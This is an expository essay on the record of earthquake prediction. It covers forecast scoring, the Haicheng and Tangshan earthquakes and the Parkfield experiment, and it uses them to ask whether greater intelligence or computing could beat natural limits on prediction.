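# What the Record of Earthquake Prediction Shows About the Limits of AI

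## What counts as a prediction, and what can limit one

Earthquake prediction is the attempt to state in advance when and where an earthquake will strike and how large it will be. The United States, China, Japan and the Soviet Union began well-funded government prediction programs in the 1960s and 1970s, but people had been looking for warning signs long before then. Rundle, Stein and colleagues (2021) write in *The complex dynamics of earthquake fault systems* that more than 100 years of effort have not given seismologists a reliable method.

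Capable people have worked on earthquake prediction for a century without achieving it. Their failure could mean that nature sets a limit no intelligence can pass, or that people lacked the intelligence and the tools, in which case a far more intelligent machine might succeed. The failure alone is consistent with both explanations. Choosing between them requires asking what would have counted as success and what kind of obstacle prevented it.

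### Prediction, forecast and early warning

In *Can you predict earthquakes?*, the US Geological Survey (USGS) says a prediction must specify the date and time, the location, and the magnitude. By that standard, the agency says, no scientist has ever predicted a major earthquake. People who disagree usually point to the Chinese city of Haicheng, which officials evacuated before a large earthquake in 1975, but seismologists still argue over that case. A prediction can include all three elements and still be too broad to be useful. The USGS gives the example of "a magnitude 4 somewhere in the US in the next 30 days," which some earthquake will always fit.

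Here, a prediction is a statement, made beforehand, that an event of a given size will happen in a given place and time window. A useful prediction is narrow. *The pursuit of reliable earthquake forecasting* (Mousavi, Cattania and Beroza, 2025) gives the imaginary example of a magnitude 7.0 earthquake in San Francisco on 15 July 2050 at 3:00 pm. City officials could order an evacuation based on such a prediction.

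A forecast gives a probability to such an event. The USGS puts the chance of a magnitude 6.7 earthquake in the Los Angeles area within 30 years at 60%, which is good enough for writing building codes but useless for deciding whether to sleep outdoors on a given night. Early warning systems, as the agency explains in *What is the difference between earthquake early warning, earthquake forecasts ...*, detect an earthquake that has already begun and alert people seconds or tens of seconds before the shaking reaches them, so they neither predict nor forecast it.

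Anyone can turn a forecast into predictions by raising an alarm whenever the probability passes some threshold, but short-term probabilities of large earthquakes are nearly always low. According to the USGS, about 5% of earthquakes worldwide are followed by a larger one nearby within a week, so an official who raised an alarm after every earthquake would be wrong about 19 times in 20. After the deadly L'Aquila earthquake of 2009, the Italian government appointed a panel of experts, the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting. The panel's *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2011) concludes that when probabilities stay low, yes-or-no predictions carry less information than the forecasts behind them.

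### Base rates

The base rate of an event is how often it happens, which determines how often a guess about it succeeds by chance. According to USGS's *Why are we having so many (or so few) earthquakes?*, the long-term average is about 16 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more a year worldwide, or 16 × 30/365 ≈ 1.32 in an average 30-day window. If they arrive independently and at a steady rate, the chance of a window with none is e^(−1.32) ≈ 0.27, so a prediction of "one somewhere in the next 30 days" comes true about 73% of the time. A person who repeats it every month will be right in roughly nine months out of twelve without knowing anything about faults. The yearly count varies widely, from 6 in 1989 to 23 in 2010, and at those rates the same guess would succeed about 39% and 85% of the time.

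Earthquakes also cluster, which makes chance success harder to define. In *Testing earthquake predictions*, Luen and Stark (2008) tested a deliberately simple rule. Whenever an earthquake of magnitude 5.5 or more happens anywhere, the rule predicts another at least as large within 21 days and 50 kilometers. Applied to a worldwide catalog for 2000 to 2004, it predicted about 5% of the earthquakes. When they shuffled the times of the earthquakes at random, fewer than one shuffle in a thousand gave a result that good. The rule's success is highly significant by the usual convention, but it reflects only the fact that some earthquakes follow others. Luen and Stark therefore recommend comparing any proposed method with a simple rule like theirs, just as one might compare a meteorologist's forecasts with the assumption that tomorrow's weather will be like today's.

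Skill is how much better a forecast does than a stated simple rule, usually the base rate. Forecasts are reliable if, for example, events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. A forecaster can be reliable without having any skill, simply by giving the long-run average every time. A researcher can make almost any method look skillful by comparing it with a weak enough rule.

### Tests and scores

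In a prospective test, the forecaster fixes the method and its predictions before the events happen. In a retrospective test, the forecaster already knows about the events and can fit the method to them. For example, a researcher who examines 20 worthless signals, each with a 5% chance of matching past earthquakes by luck, has a 64% chance of finding at least one that does (1 − 0.95^20). *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (2025), a review of the field, also describes pseudo-prospective tests, in which modelers use past data but imitate the conditions of a real forecast. The review warns that knowledge of the later events can still influence the modelers indirectly.

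The distinction applies to recent work with machine learning. *預測地震有曙光？* (2026), a July article in the Taiwanese outlet TechNews, describes a study in *Nature Communications* that used a pattern-finding algorithm to search earthquake catalogs. The search found unusual clustering of small earthquakes weeks to months before some large ones, but not before others. Such a change is a precursor if it signals a coming earthquake. But the researchers were looking at earthquakes they knew had happened, and a catalog search of that kind cannot show how often the same pattern would raise a false alarm in future.

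A 30% forecast can't be marked right or wrong on a single day, so probability forecasts need a different kind of score. The most common is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If it rains on three days out of ten, a forecaster who says 30% every day, which is the base rate, scores (3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²)/10 = 0.21. A second forecaster, who says 80% on two of the rainy days and 20% on the other eight days, scores (2 × 0.2² + 0.8² + 7 × 0.2²)/10 = 0.10. Skill can be expressed as 1 minus the second score divided by the first, here 1 − 0.10/0.21 ≈ 0.52, meaning the second forecaster's error is about half that of the base-rate forecaster.

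The Brier score is insensitive to large relative differences between forecasts of rare events. The Italian panel imagined a long-term forecast that gives a small area a 0.01% chance of an earthquake, and a second forecast that takes account of recent small tremors and raises the chance to 1%. If the earthquake comes, the squared errors are 0.9998 and 0.9801, which are nearly the same even though the second forecast gave the earthquake a hundred times the probability. Information gain reflects this difference. It compares the probability a forecast gave to what happened with the probability a reference forecast gave, as a log ratio averaged per event. *Testing long-term earthquake forecasts* (2008) traces the use of such a score for earthquakes to Kagan and Knopoff in 1977. In the panel's example, the earthquake adds log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 bits. The quiet periods also count, and the higher forecast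 was slightly worse in each of them. If 1% is the true frequency, there are 99 quiet periods for every earthquake. Together they subtract about 1.4 bits, so the net gain is about 5.2 bits per earthquake.

*Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (2010) compares real forecasts with a perfect one written in hindsight, for a five-year window with ten earthquakes. The hindsight forecast, which puts every earthquake in its correct cell of the map and the magnitude scale, would have a log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability given to everything that happened) of about −10. Typical real forecasts scored about −100. The difference is 9 natural-log units, or about 13 bits, per earthquake, so the hindsight forecast gave each earthquake about 8,000 times the probability that a typical real forecast did.

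### Ceilings and headroom

The ceiling on a forecasting task is the best performance any agent could reach with given data and tools. It falls short of a perfect score because no forecaster has hindsight. Headroom is the distance between the best human performance and the ceiling. For example, if a bent coin lands heads a quarter of the time, a forecaster who knows only the coin's record can do no better than say 25% before each toss, however intelligent they are. The resulting Brier score of 0.1875 is the irreducible error. With film of the coin in flight, a fast enough calculation might predict how it will land. The ceiling therefore depends on the data and tools as well as the coin, so a claim that something "cannot be predicted" means little unless we know what data the forecaster has.

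Zhuang and Sornette (2026), in *How to quantify earthquake predictability?*, define the ceiling for earthquakes as an information gain. Their zero point is complete randomness, in which earthquakes arrive at a constant average rate with no memory of one another. Their top is a forecaster who knows the true process that generates earthquakes. Between the two sits ETAS, the epidemic-type aftershock sequence model, the standard statistical forecast in which each earthquake raises the chance of more. In its simplest form the expected rate of earthquakes at time t is

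λ(t) = μ + Σ κ(mᵢ) g(t − tᵢ),

where μ is a steady background rate and the sum runs over all past earthquakes. The factor κ grows with an earthquake's magnitude mᵢ, and g shrinks as time passes since it struck. Zhuang and Sornette then split the total predictability into three parts:

H(random) − H(true) = [H(random) − L(ETAS)] + [L(ETAS) − L(new)] + [L(new) − H(true)].

L is a model's average log loss, a penalty for giving low probability to what happens. H is the loss that remains even for someone who knows the process. The first bracket is what ETAS already captures, the second is what a new model adds, and the third is what nobody has captured yet. While ETAS remains the best forecast, the headroom is the sum of the last two brackets.

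Nobody knows H(true), so nobody can calculate the headroom from this equation. Zhuang and Sornette do describe one sign of headroom, which is that a model forecasts real earthquakes better than artificial ones generated from its own equations. Such a model must be treating the Earth as more random than it is. They say ETAS-type models may do this, because real faults have a fixed geometry and long-lived patterns of stress that simple versions leave out. That would be evidence of some headroom, but it wouldn't measure how much.

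### Five things that can set a ceiling

The most ordinary limit on a prediction is that nobody can measure the state it depends on. A physical forecast of a fault requires knowing its stress, friction and shape many kilometers down, and Mousavi and colleagues point out that good enough observations are often missing. The available recordings are not encouraging. Two laser strainmeters, which measure tiny deformations of rock, were running about 20 kilometers from the epicenter of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake and picked up no warning signal. According to the Italian panel, any earlier slip at the point where the rupture began amounted to less than 0.00005% of the earthquake's seismic moment, a standard measure of its size.

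Chaos is the growth of tiny differences in a system's starting state until they change the outcome. It gives a system a predictability horizon, the time after which a forecast is no better than the base rate. Rundle and colleagues describe a hypothesis that faults behave this way. Under this hypothesis, every earthquake starts as a tiny one, a few cascade into large ones, and nothing distinguishes those few at the start, so there would be no precursor to find. The L'Aquila measurements are consistent with this, though they only limit how big a preparatory slip could have been. A stronger version holds that the crust is permanently on the verge of failure, so any small rupture might grow into a large one at any time. The Italian panel objected that this cannot be strictly true of a fault system of finite size, because the largest ruptures relieve the stress and are followed by a relatively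 quiet period.

There may also be too few past events to learn from. Instruments have recorded earthquakes for about a century, while the more active faults around L'Aquila rupture every 500 to 2,000 years, so for many faults the instrumental record covers less than one full cycle. A short record can mislead by making chance patterns look regular. Rundle and colleagues compare apparent regularities in the timing of earthquakes to the long runs of heads that turn up if one tosses a coin enough times.

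Reflexivity is the effect of a forecast on the thing it forecasts. It can limit predictions about markets but not about earthquakes, because a forecast doesn't change the stress on a fault. If traders believe a prediction that share prices will crash in March, they sell in February, and the crash comes early, in some other form, or perhaps not at all. A forecaster can look for a prediction that will still hold after everyone has reacted to it, but there may be none precise enough to be useful, and whether a prediction holds also depends on how much people trust the forecaster.

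True randomness is the limit that no measurement could remove. Standard quantum mechanics gives only a probability for when a particular radioactive atom will decay. The chance that it decays within one half-life is 50%, so no forecaster can achieve a long-run Brier score better than 0.25 for that event. Most of the randomness in a model like ETAS instead represents what the modelers have not measured or understood, and the Italian panel notes that it varies with the information the forecaster has.

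### What more computing could relieve

Zhuang and Sornette expect only incremental gains from fitting existing models better. They think substantial gains require models that capture more of the structure in earthquakes, or new observations that carry information about future earthquakes that the catalog lacks. Computing helps mostly with the search for structure, which brings forecasts closer to the limit set by existing data. It can raise that limit only indirectly, for instance if it helps people build better instruments.

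When a prediction is limited by an unmeasured state, computing can extract more information from existing recordings, but it cannot recover a signal that never reached a sensor. Mousavi and colleagues describe a swarm of earthquakes in Oklahoma for which deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) produced a catalog with roughly ten times as many earthquakes as the standard one. Computing can also help when events are scarce. Researchers can train a model on simulated earthquakes, or train it in one region and adjust it to another, and a better learning method needs fewer examples. But the simulations are only as good as the physics in them, and the physics of how large ruptures start is uncertain.

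More computing improves predictions of chaotic systems up to a point. Forecasters can run finer models, and run them many times from slightly different starting states, until measurement errors dominate. Weather forecasts have improved a great deal this way. The benefit is harder to judge for reflexive systems, because it depends on who else has the computers. A lone trader with a superior model might profit from it for years, but if every trader has the same model, prices will already reflect most of the information it provides. More computing does not help predict when a single atom will decay.

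## The Haicheng and Tangshan earthquakes, 1975 and 1976

On the evening of 4 February 1975, a magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck near Haicheng, in Liaoning Province in northeastern China. Officials had ordered evacuations earlier that day, and people cite this earthquake more often than any other as a successful prediction. Less than eighteen months later, another earthquake destroyed the city of Tangshan, about 400 kilometers to the southwest, and killed about 242,000 people. Officials had issued no warning, although the same national program was monitoring both regions with the same methods.

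### China's monitoring program

China's earthquake prediction program began after destructive earthquakes near Xingtai, south of Beijing, in 1966. Premier Zhou Enlai visited the area, and Mao Zedong declared that China must learn to predict earthquakes. The New Zealand seismologist Robin Adams (1976), in *The Haicheng, China, Earthquake of 4 February, 1975*, gives a practical reason for this goal. Much of the population lived in simple houses that engineers could not make earthquake-resistant, so the best hope was to get people out in time. From about 1970, a State Seismological Bureau in Beijing coordinated the work, and provincial brigades ran most of the instruments.

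They measured nearly every proposed precursor, including small earthquakes, the tilt and height of the ground, well levels, gravity, magnetism, electric currents in the soil and radon gas in groundwater. Liaoning alone had about 250 full-time workers and some 10,000 part-time observers, who read simple ammeters and reported cloudy well water or strange animal behavior. Adams asked about the animals but learned of no controlled experiments. The plan was to collect every possible sign first and find out later which ones worked, as successes and failures accumulated, which is a reasonable way to look for candidates if someone counts the failures.

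The politics of the time discouraged counting them. During the Cultural Revolution the government persecuted scientists but made an exception for seismologists, according to Science Friday's *The Rise And Fall Of Earthquake Prediction*. Chinese colleagues told Adams, "Chairman Mao told us to predict earthquakes, so we had to." That's Mags' *This Day in History* says belief in prediction became a mark of loyalty to the Party.

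### The days before the Haicheng earthquake

For three decades, outsiders had few documents to work from. In 2006, Kelin Wang of the Geological Survey of Canada and colleagues reconstructed the events from formerly classified papers and interviews with people involved. Science Friday retells their findings, and *A genuine quake prediction, or inspired guesswork?* (2006), a post on the geology blog Highly Allochthonous, quotes a summary of them.

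The Bureau issued the first of two "middle-term" predictions in June 1974, for an earthquake within one to two years. *The success of the prediction of Haicheng earthquake* (Peng, 2008) quotes the report that the Bureau sent to China's State Council. Most delegates at its June meeting expected a magnitude of about 5 to 6, somewhere in a region that included Beijing, Tianjin and the northern Bohai Sea. Their evidence included a survey line in southern Liaoning where the ground had shifted 2.5 millimeters since September 1973, compared with 0.1 millimeters a year before then. They also mentioned the unusually dry weather. After the earthquake, Adams heard that the meeting had picked out southern Liaoning, rather than this wider region.

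On 20 December officials told local governments to expect an earthquake of up to magnitude 5, and one of about that size came two days later. The provincial earthquake office then predicted another by 5 January. It never came, but 600 workers stayed away from an oil field because of the warning. Around the same time, a false alarm near the city of Yingkou kept people out of their houses for two days in midwinter.

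The foreshocks began on 1 February with a tremor of magnitude 0.4, about 20 kilometers from a seismograph station near Yingkou. The station had apparently never recorded a tremor so close. Activity rose sharply on the evening of 3 February. The station recorded 527 foreshocks in all, 388 of them between midnight and noon on 4 February. The largest came at 7:51 that morning, with a magnitude of 4.7 according to Adams and 5.1 according to Science Friday. Activity declined after noon.

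In Peng's account, the seismic station at Shipengyu, in Yingkou County, reported to the provincial seismic bureau, which told the provincial leadership that a great earthquake was coming in the Haicheng area. At 10:30 a.m. on 4 February the leadership telephoned an order to the whole province. At 2 p.m. officials from Haicheng and Yingkou counties met army leaders and agreed to halt dangerous chemical production, watch the reservoirs and move people out of unsafe buildings. The main shock came at 7:36 p.m.

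Adams's informants said the afternoon warning gave a two-day window, but Wang's team found that the warnings in the last 24 hours before the earthquake gave the correct place, too low a magnitude and no time. Wang's team also found no official short-term prediction, meaning one for the next few months. Adams, however, had heard that the Bureau told the province on 13 January to expect a large earthquake soon.

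Cao Xianqing, a former army officer who ran the earthquake office in Yingkou County and supervised its amateur observers, had been more certain than other local officials that an earthquake was coming. In late January he organized rescue and transport teams, thousands of items of winter clothing and more than 55,000 pounds of baked food. He later explained his reasoning. Nautilus' *The Last of the Earthquake Predictors* (2016) says it rested partly on foreshocks and mostly on superstition. Cao had read in a book of historical records that heavy autumn rain, such as fell in 1974, would "surely be followed" by a winter earthquake, though there is no known reason why it should be.

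The evacuation was uneven. Some local officials ordered people out after the morning's large foreshock, and many residents left without being told to. In Shipengyu a film operator showed movies outdoors to draw people from their homes. The afternoon order did not cover Anshan, an industrial city of about a million people some 50 kilometers north of the epicenter.

The Haicheng earthquake killed 2,041 people in a region of about a million. Organized evacuation saved lives where it happened, but nobody can say how many, because other factors also kept the death toll down. Many wood-framed houses withstood the shaking. The most dangerous buildings were newer ones made of unreinforced brick and concrete, mainly schools, offices and department stores, and most of these were empty when the earthquake struck in the early evening.

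### The account that reached other countries

Months after the earthquake, the Chinese Communist Party announced that a successful prediction had saved thousands of lives. In July 1975, Science News reported the claim under the headline *Chinese Predict Quake?* Adams visited the area that September with the head of the provincial brigade and was, as far as he knew, the first foreign seismologist to see it. According to Adams, scientists had narrowed the prediction in stages, using first the pattern of past earthquakes, then the tilting ground and finally the foreshocks. He called Haicheng the first major earthquake that anyone had predicted well enough to act on. He also reported the false alarm and his hosts' admission that they had been lucky. If the earthquake had struck later, in the early morning, many people would probably have gone back indoors.

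He could learn only that casualties were "very few." Early reports put the deaths below 300, according to That's Mags. In *earthquake research china*, the USGS called the prediction an "extraordinary achievement" and suggested that 100,000 casualties might have been expected without it.

Foreign scientists were ready to believe the Chinese announcement. The theory of plate tectonics had recently overturned much of geology, and the USGS seismologist Susan Hough told Science Friday that some people saw the announcement as confirming what the new science implied. This optimism predated Haicheng. In 1971 Don Anderson, head of the seismology laboratory at the California Institute of Technology, said that with enough money it should be possible to forecast an earthquake in a given area to within a week. In 1978 the USGS put $15.76 million into prediction, over half of its research budget according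 to Nautilus.

The 2006 reconstruction found that foreshocks alone triggered the final decisions to warn and evacuate, and that some of the other anomalies came from nearby irrigation. Wang's team called the prediction "a blend of confusion, empirical analysis, intuitive judgment, and good luck," but still considered it legitimate. Hough, too, called Haicheng the only large earthquake predicted so far, although her own agency says that no scientist has ever predicted one. Whether Haicheng was predicted depends largely on the definition of a prediction. The warning was useful, but it stated no time and too small a magnitude, so it does not meet the definition used here.

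### Tangshan and the argument over neglected warnings

The Tangshan earthquake, of magnitude 7.8, struck at 3:42 a.m. on 28 July 1976. The official count was about 242,000 dead in a region of 1.5 million people, and many people believe the true number was two or three times higher. The government did not know that a fault ran directly beneath the city. There were no foreshocks in the preceding months, so officials lacked the one sign that had moved them to act at Haicheng, and a better analyst could not have found it in the same seismograph records.

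Some Chinese scientists argue that there were other signs and that officials ignored them. Peng, who worked at the earthquake-precautions headquarters in the Dalian area during both events, makes this case in detail. The 1974 report to the State Council had already led to a joint monitoring group for the area around Beijing, Tianjin and Tangshan. From March 1976 observers reported ground fissures, an explosion in a coal mine, oil spurting from disused wells and, in Tangshan, a distorted well pipe. Two scientists at the Bureau's Geological Institute had told several meetings to expect shocks of about magnitude 7 at two places near Tangshan. Earthquakes of magnitude 7.1 and 6.9 struck those places after the main shock. Delegates took their evidence to a meeting in Tangshan on 12–21 July. Peng alleges that the chairman closed it hurriedly to pursue a position in Beijing and passed no warning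 to the city or the State Council.

Officials may well have handled the reports badly, but it is much less clear that better handling would have produced a usable prediction. The fissures at the top of Peng's list were 560 kilometers from Tangshan, and a circle of that radius covers about a million square kilometers. Fissures and mine explosions probably occur somewhere in an area that large in many ordinary years. Peng gives no date by which the two scientists expected their earthquakes. He credits the 1974 report with anticipating both Haicheng and Tangshan, which was easier because the report covered so much of northern China. He also treats the scarcity of anomalies near Haicheng on the eve of that earthquake as a danger sign, which means that no observation could have been reassuring, since both many anomalies and few would count as warnings.

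*Revisiting the predictability of the Haicheng and Tangshan earthquakes* (2020) defends prediction more systematically, by pooling all the kinds of anomalies that observers had reportedly recorded in advance. The number of anomalies accelerated before the earthquakes, which the paper treats as evidence that the earthquakes were predictable. But the test is retrospective, and counting anomalies before two known earthquakes cannot show how often their number rose in the same way without an earthquake following.

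The counts could also have risen because people were watching more closely. Adams writes that after the June 1974 meeting, the Liaoning brigade added seismograph stations and relied more on its part-time observers. People who have been told to expect an earthquake will report more oddities even if the ground is doing nothing unusual. Comparing these counts with those from equally intense observation in years without an earthquake could separate the two explanations.

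### Foreshocks as an alarm

Foreshocks are the best candidate for a real warning sign at Haicheng, but seismologists can identify a foreshock only after a larger earthquake has followed it. Highly Allochthonous explains that a seismologist could not tell from a single earthquake's data whether it was a foreshock, a main shock or an aftershock.

A larger earthquake follows within days of only about one moderate shock in 20. A province that evacuates after every moderate shock will therefore have, on average, 19 false alarms before its first success, and there is a 36% chance (0.95^20) that its first 20 evacuations will all be false alarms. If each evacuation lasts two days, like the one near Yingkou, 19 false alarms will keep people outdoors for 38 days.

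Most of the larger earthquakes that followed would also be only slightly larger, since a magnitude 5.1 after a magnitude 5.0 counts. Earthquakes become roughly ten times rarer with each whole unit of magnitude, so only about one in 100 of the larger earthquakes that follow a magnitude 5 shock would reach magnitude 7. An official who ordered an evacuation after every magnitude 5 shock would therefore see an earthquake that large follow about once in 2,000 evacuations (0.05 × 0.01). At such odds, a simple precaution like sleeping in a sturdier building for a few nights might still be worthwhile, but evacuating a city would be much harder to justify.

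The officials in Liaoning had not just one moderate shock to consider but hundreds of shocks within four days, in a place that had been quiet. The chance of a large earthquake was presumably well above one in 2,000, but calculating it would require knowing how many similar swarms die away without one. The chance can't be derived from the physics of this swarm either. *The Foreshock Sequence of the February, 4, 1975, Haicheng Earthquake (M=7.3)* places nearly all of the early foreshocks within a volume about two kilometers across. The main shock probably began on a different fault, about six kilometers to the south. The foreshocks added so little stress there that they are unlikely to have triggered it directly.

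### One success among uncounted warnings

The Haicheng warning was one of many. Chinese seismologists met every year, and Science Friday reports that the meetings commonly ended with predictions. Adams understood that the June 1974 meeting had identified two other areas as likely to have a major earthquake, but he could not find out which. According to Nautilus, some residents refused to leave home in February 1975 because they had already heard a string of false alarms.

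The value of the Haicheng success as evidence depends heavily on how many other warnings failed. Suppose a good method's warnings come true half the time and a poor method's come true one time in 20. If Haicheng had been the only warning, its success would be ten times as likely under the good method (0.5 against 0.05). If there had been ten warnings and the other nine had failed, the chance of exactly one success would be about 1% with the good method (10 × 0.5^10) and about 32% with the poor one (10 × 0.05 × 0.95^9), so the record would favor the poor method by about 32 to 1. With one success, it takes only four failures for the record to favor the poor method.

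A longer list of successes has the same problem. Li and Yang (2009) write in *The dawn of successful prediction of major earthquakes* that Chinese scientists have predicted many major earthquakes since 1949, and they attribute foreign pessimism about prediction to several failures. To judge the methods, one would need a record of every warning the program issued, with its date, place and magnitude, and of the large earthquakes it missed.

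## The awaited earthquakes at Parkfield and Tokai

Nobody outside China could count the failed warnings that accompanied the Haicheng prediction. American seismologists set up a cleaner test in 1985, when they published the place, size and likely dates of one earthquake and filled the area with instruments to record it. They chose Parkfield, a California town of 18 people on the San Andreas fault, halfway between San Francisco and Los Angeles. By then Japan had committed to predicting a far larger earthquake in the Tokai district, west of Tokyo. Both programs were based on the assumption that a given stretch of fault produces similar earthquakes at fairly regular intervals.

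### Why earthquakes might recur regularly

The two sides of the San Andreas fault move past each other at about 3.5 centimeters a year. They creep continuously along some stretches, but elsewhere they stick, and the surrounding rock bends until the fault slips. After the 1906 San Francisco earthquake, the geologist H. F. Reid proposed that the next earthquake is likely once the strain released by the last one has built up again. If strain builds up at a steady rate and each earthquake releases the same amount, the earthquakes will come at equal intervals. Seismologists call such repeats characteristic earthquakes.

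Parkfield looked like the best place to find earthquake precursors. *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment* (Bakun and Lindh, 1985) describes a stuck patch about 25 kilometers long between a creeping section to the northwest and a locked section to the southeast. Bakun and Lindh assumed that each magnitude 6 earthquake moves the patch by 60 centimeters and that the plates reload it at 2.8 centimeters a year, so reloading takes about 21 years.

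The earthquakes also resembled one another. In *Parkfield, San Andreas, and the quest for a 'crystal ball'*, the geophysicist Tkalčić (2026) recalls that seismograms from 1922, 1934 and 1966 were almost identical. In both 1934 and 1966, a magnitude 5.1 foreshock came 17 minutes before the main shock. An irrigation pipe that crossed the fault broke about nine hours before the 1966 earthquake. If the fault had started slipping by then, good instruments might detect similar slip before the next earthquake.

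### The 1985 calculation

Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck Parkfield in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. The intervals are 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years, with a mean of 21.8 and a standard deviation of 7.2. Adding the mean to 1966 gives 1988, but five intervals are too few to give a narrow window. If they are independent draws from a bell curve, the 95% range for the next interval is

21.8 ± 2.78 × 7.2 × √(1 + 1/5) ≈ 21.8 ± 22 years,

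where 2.78 is the standard multiplier for a sample of five. The next earthquake could then have come at any time between 1966 and 2010.

Bakun and Lindh reached a much narrower window by treating 1934 as an exception. That earthquake came about ten years early, but the next one came in 1966, 44 years after 1922, or twice the usual interval. They proposed that the fault always breaks by the time stress reaches a fixed threshold but that a nearby shock can occasionally set it off sooner, so an earthquake could be early but never late. The possible trigger in 1934 was a magnitude 5.0 shock three kilometers away, which struck 55 hours before the main shock and ruptured toward the place where the main shock began.

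They numbered the six earthquakes in order, left out the fifth, and fitted a straight line to the other five dates:

T = 1836.2 + 21.7n.

All five dates fall within about a year and a half of this line. The line gives the start of 1988 for the seventh earthquake, with a 95% range of plus or minus 5.2 years, so Bakun and Lindh expected it before 1993. Fitting the same kind of line to all six dates gives roughly 1983, plus or minus 17 years, so leaving out one earthquake removed about two thirds of the uncertainty.

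In a note at the end of the paper, Bakun and Lindh warned that the 95% figure had extremely limited significance with so few data. A different method gave a 67% chance of an earthquake by spring 1993, and assuming a steady random rate of one every 21.9 years gave 31%. The National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council, a federal advisory body, nevertheless endorsed the 95% figure. According to *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment*, the prediction was the first the council had approved.

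### Objections to the forecast

James Savage, a geophysicist at the USGS, thought the forecast depended on a contrived explanation of the 1934 earthquake. Savage (1991), in *Criticism of some forecasts of the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council*, put the chance of an earthquake between 1985 and 1993 at about 60%, give or take 20 percentage points. Savage (1993), in *The Parkfield prediction fallacy*, added that the window was too long because it allowed for the earthquake to come before 1985, although everyone in 1985 knew it had not happened. Without that allowance, the 95% limit fell in October 1991.

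The forecast window ended without the earthquake. The chance of this was 5% under the approved forecast, 40% under Savage's estimate and 69% under a steady random rate. The quiet years favored the random rate over the approved forecast by about 14 to 1, but over Savage's estimate by less than 2 to 1. They were strong evidence against the narrow window but weak evidence against a looser form of regular recurrence.

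Kagan (1997), in *Statistical Aspects of Parkfield Earthquake Sequence and Parkfield Prediction Experiment*, questioned whether the regularity of Parkfield's earthquakes needed any explanation other than chance. If earthquakes strike a fault at random, at a constant average rate, five successive intervals will be at least as even as Parkfield's about 1.6% of the time. That figure overstates the evidence against chance, because Parkfield attracted attention for having such an even record. A search of 60 random records of the same length would, on average, find about one as even. Kagan concluded that the data could not decisively rule out chance.

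However, Kagan's own estimate may have been too low. He put the yearly chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6 or more at Parkfield below 1% if the random model was right. One came seven and a half years after he published, and at that rate the chance of one coming so soon was at most about 7%.

Researchers can test the hypothesis faster by pooling many faults. In the early 1990s Kagan and David Jackson, both at the University of California, Los Angeles, did this with seismic gaps, stretches of a plate boundary that have gone a long time without a large earthquake. As LibreTexts' *The Seismic Gap Theory* explains, they checked a 1979 forecast of where large earthquakes would fill gaps against the earthquakes of the following ten years. The match was poor. Jackson and Kagan (2006) write in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes* that the original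 characteristic model has failed comprehensive tests, and that later versions are harder to refute because they have more adjustable parameters.

Defenders of long-term forecasting can point to the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake, south of San Francisco. Scholz (1997) recounts in *What Ever Happened to Earthquake Prediction?* that Lindh had identified the fault segment in 1983 as likely to break within a few decades, because it had slipped less than its neighbors in 1906. Scholz and others published similar forecasts before the earthquake. But an earthquake is much more likely to fall within a window of decades than within Parkfield's shorter one, and one success is weak evidence unless we know how many other segments seismologists had flagged.

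### What the instruments recorded in 2004

The earthquake came on 28 September 2004, more than 11 years after the window closed. Its magnitude was 6.0, as expected, and it stayed within the expected section of the fault. In *Introduction to the Special Issue on the 2004 Parkfield Earthquake*, Harris and Arrowsmith (2006) list three differences: it had no magnitude 5 foreshock, it ruptured mainly northwest instead of southeast, and it began near Gold Hill, at the opposite end of the segment from the 1966 starting point, roughly 20 kilometers away. The distance was a serious miss for the experiment's design, because Langbein had written before the earthquake, in *Earthquake Research at Parkfield*, that such an experiment is possible only where scientists think they know the starting point to within about 10 kilometers.

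The instruments were still close enough for a sensitive search for warning signs. *Recordings of the 2004 Parkfield earthquake on the General Earthquake Observation System* (2006) describes 11 stations between 0.5 and 12 kilometers from the rupture. Twenty-five seconds before the earthquake, they showed no unusual strain at a sensitivity of 10⁻¹¹, equivalent to a change of a hundredth of a millimeter in the length of a 1,000-kilometer rod. Other sensors measured water levels in wells and magnetic and electric fields, and Harris and Arrowsmith report nothing statistically significant from any of them.

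*Continuous borehole strain and pore pressure in the near field* (Johnston, Borcherdt and colleagues, 2006) used the strain records to set an upper limit on how much the fault could have slipped just before it broke. Any such slip covered a patch less than 30 meters across, was smaller than a magnitude 2.2 earthquake, and had less than about three millionths of the main shock's seismic moment. Strain changed slightly at a few sites in the 24 hours before the earthquake, but the changes were not significant and did not have the form that accelerating slip would produce.

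The experiment was meant to help settle whether faults slip slowly before an earthquake. In laboratory experiments, rock surfaces always slip slowly before they slip suddenly. If faults behave the same way on a large enough scale, instruments should detect the slow slip. Under the rival model, rupture starts at a point and spreads, with no slow slip to detect. The 2004 measurements rule out the large, easily measured slow slip that the broken pipe had suggested, but not slow slip on a tiny patch. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such a localized start "precludes useful prediction of damaging earthquakes." One earthquake can't establish that for all faults, and even at Parkfield, two of the earlier earthquakes had magnitude 5 foreshocks.

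The measurements also fit the hypothesis that large earthquakes start like small ones. The seismologist Lucy Jones says on Science Friday that an earthquake's size depends on how far the rupture travels before it stops. If that distance depends only on what the rupture meets along the way, instruments at the starting point will never be enough to predict the earthquake's size, and a forecaster would need to know the state of the whole fault.

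### Two different failures

The earthquake's late arrival and the missing precursor are evidence about different limits. Better reasoning could have prevented the error in timing. Savage gave a more cautious forecast from the same six dates, and the 95% range calculated from the raw intervals included 2004. A more intelligent analyst in 1985 would probably have published a wider window, but it would have been too wide for anyone to know when to expect the earthquake.

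A better analyst would have had little to work with in the strain records, because any signal at the start of the rupture was too small for the sensors to detect. Better sensors nearer the starting point might have recorded something, but nobody knew where to put them.

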